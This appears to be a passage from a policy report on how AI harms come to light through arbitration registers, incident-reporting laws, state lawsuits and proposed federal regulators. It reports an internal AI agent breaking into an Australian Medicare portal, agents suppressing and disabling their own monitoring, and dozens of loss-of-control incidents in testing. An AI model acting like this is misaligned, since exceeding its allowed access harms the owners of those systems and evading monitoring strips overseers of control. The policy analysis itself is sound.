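California's arbitration data names the company but not the hazard, which a few more columns could describe. If the ten fasting users all went to arbitration, a register might show ten claims of "physical injury" involving "eating disorder safeguard" and the same version of the chatbot. The public would learn roughly what the complaints allege, how they ended and whether they form a pattern, while the internal documents would stay private.

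California requires the arbitration provider to file the register entry, so a claim under OpenAI's employment agreement could go unrecorded if the two sides chose their own arbitrator. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the company to file the entry, much as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's repealed 2017 rule would have done. A company could still keep a claim off the register by settling before arbitration began.

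**A duty to tell a regulator**

Carmakers already have to give their federal regulator regular reports of claims that blame a defect for a death or injury. Congress imposed this requirement in 2000, after a scandal over defective tires. It covers claims that never reach a court, so settling a claim early does not hide it from the regulator.

The Consumer Product Safety Act has a weaker rule. A manufacturer must report a product to the government after three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries end in a settlement or a win for the plaintiff within a set two-year period. Claims that begin and end in arbitration do not count toward the three.

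If 5 percent of a chatbot's injured users bring a successful claim, as in the earlier example, the first such claim would come, on average, from about the twentieth victim and the third from about the sixtieth. A rule that required a report of every claim would therefore alert a regulator roughly 40 injuries earlier than one that required a report only after the third, and earlier still if it also covered serious complaints to customer support.

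A duty to report every claim to a regulator would probably reveal more than a sunshine rule or a register, because it is the hardest to avoid by settling. The regulator would learn what each complaint alleged, how it ended and what pattern the complaints formed, but the public would learn only what the regulator published.

Companies could avoid reporting a claim by classifying it as a billing dispute or a matter of mental illness rather than safety. The regulator also has to read the reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had such reports about General Motors' small cars and still missed the ignition switch defect.

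### What counts as an incident

Incident reporting does not depend on anyone making a claim. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

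- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

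SB 53 probably would not require a company to file a report if a user died by suicide after months of conversations in which its chatbot discussed methods, even if the company's own systems had flagged the conversations. One death is far below the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties, and the case would involve no unauthorized access to the model's weights. The family could argue that the company lost control of the model, but a chatbot answering a user in the ordinary way is not an obvious example of that.

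**The Medicare breach**

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament, reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from another health agency. The agent then retrieved public and non-public files from the portal, as Coker (2026) also reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

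The breach does not fit SB 53's definition well either. It injured nobody and did not involve stolen weights. The agent got past the Australian government's security, but the published accounts do not describe it deceiving OpenAI. Amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, so a serious break-in that hurts no one can go unreported.

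A different OpenAI incident comes closer, since it resembles the fourth kind of event on California's list. In October the company reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI could still dispute whether the agents were deceptive or the risk catastrophic.

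**New York, Illinois and Europe**

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, even if they only reasonably believe one has occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). That makes it harder to delay a report by continuing to investigate. But according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, legislators replaced much of the bill with text similar to California's. The suicide and the Medicare breach would therefore probably fall outside it too.

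A developer may also be able to comply with New York's RAISE Act by following another law or guidance document that does not require incident reports to the state, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, including one that directly or indirectly leads to a single death or serious harm to someone's health. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed sets deadlines of 10 days for a death and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, a developer should report a death if it suspects its model is reasonably likely to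 have contributed.

The suicide would therefore probably count in Europe, although a company could insist that it saw no causal link. The Medicare breach might count as a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI could argue that this exempts an internal agent. It is also unclear whether the company would have to report an incident involving an Australian portal to the EU.

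| | Deadline | Suicide after chatbot conversations | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, including for a reasonable belief | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| EU rules and code | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Report likely | Unclear |

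An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An audit could catch a skipped hacking test before anything went wrong. How much it reveals will depend on which records the auditors can demand and how much of their findings the company has to publish. A company might also choose a lenient auditor, and auditors have a reason not to be too critical of clients they want to keep.

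**What the deadlines would have changed**

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach internally by August 12, 54 days after it happened. The company told Australia 29 days later, on September 10. If the laws had covered the breach, California's deadline would have been about August 27, roughly 14 days before OpenAI told Australia, and New York's would have been August 15, about 26 days before. Neither law would have shortened the first 54 days, because the deadlines start only when the company discovers an incident.

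OpenAI found the breach when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the attack on Hugging Face. A company that never searched its old records would have had nothing to report. A reporting law therefore needs to require monitoring too, or it gives careless companies an advantage over careful ones.

The report also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI has said it wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared its early findings sooner.

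A report under SB 53 would not have solved this problem, since it would have gone to an office in California. The law does not require developers to notify the owner of a system that their model has broken into. Adding that requirement would be useful, because the owner has the most urgent need to know.

**Who can read the reports**

Incident reports to California contain only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The state can look for patterns in these reports, but it does not automatically get the developer's internal documents. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their models internally.

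The public cannot obtain any of these through a records request, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of a security hole could help an attacker. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with anonymized information, which may not identify the company, like the awards published by the American Arbitration Association.

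Members of the public can also file reports, so a bereaved family could tell the state about a suicide. The office must review developers' reports, but it doesn't have to review the family's.

### When governments investigate and sue

As in *Waffle House*, private contracts cannot stop a government from suing. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of putting speed and profit ahead of safety and ignoring expert warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*.

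Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Shortly before, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). That settlement may have encouraged the states to sue.

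The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety while ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the complaints share the same lawyers and many identical passages. They are therefore not the result of eight independent investigations. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

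The states relied partly on OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack and on warnings from whistleblowers. Their complaints therefore do more to set out a pattern in one place than to reveal the company's internal documents, which are more likely to come out later through discovery. Nine state courts, including Florida's, are handling similar claims, so OpenAI may have to persuade several judges to seal the same document.

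**What California's suit disclosed**

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on September 30. An attorney general can use this legal demand for information before deciding whether to sue, while an injured user normally has to file a case first and then wait for discovery.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which requires a personal injury. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* reveals that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

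Like Uber's two totals, these figures may not measure the same thing. For example, OpenAI could have published only the incidents that affected outsiders, but told the state about minor ones too. Nobody outside the company can check this without a list of the incidents. The gap is good evidence that voluntary disclosure leaves a lot out, though it reveals little about how dangerous the other 53 incidents were.

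The investigation also shows how a company can resist. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of every incident. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports.

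OpenAI's potential penalty, and therefore its reason to settle, depends heavily on how the judge counts violations. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI organizations that California sued. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, but $5 billion if it counted a misleading safety claim separately for each of a million Californian users.

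A settlement with a state is usually public, unlike one with an injured user, so people can read what the company paid and promised. But a state settlement can still end the case before internal documents enter the court file. Companies can also reduce the risk of a deception suit by saying less about safety. SB 53 makes this harder by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and prohibiting materially misleading statements about whether they follow it.

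### Three proposals for a federal AI regulator

A federal regulator could ask for test results without waiting for a lawsuit or an incident. Three late-2026 proposals in Congress would create such a regulator in the Commerce Department, let it block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer.

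Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create evaluations but not binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The developer in the hacking example would then presumably have to produce the missing test or explain why it had none. But approval before release might not have caught the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was using that agent internally.

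The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see internal documents and spot a pattern of failures in time to prevent harm. An official might have seen the engineer's memo about fasting before the user went to hospital. The public would not necessarily see the memo, and a company could still try to keep damaging discussions out of the documents that evaluators read.

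The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A hospital that had no contract with the developer could then sue in open court if an agent damaged its network, though it might accept a confidential settlement first. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.
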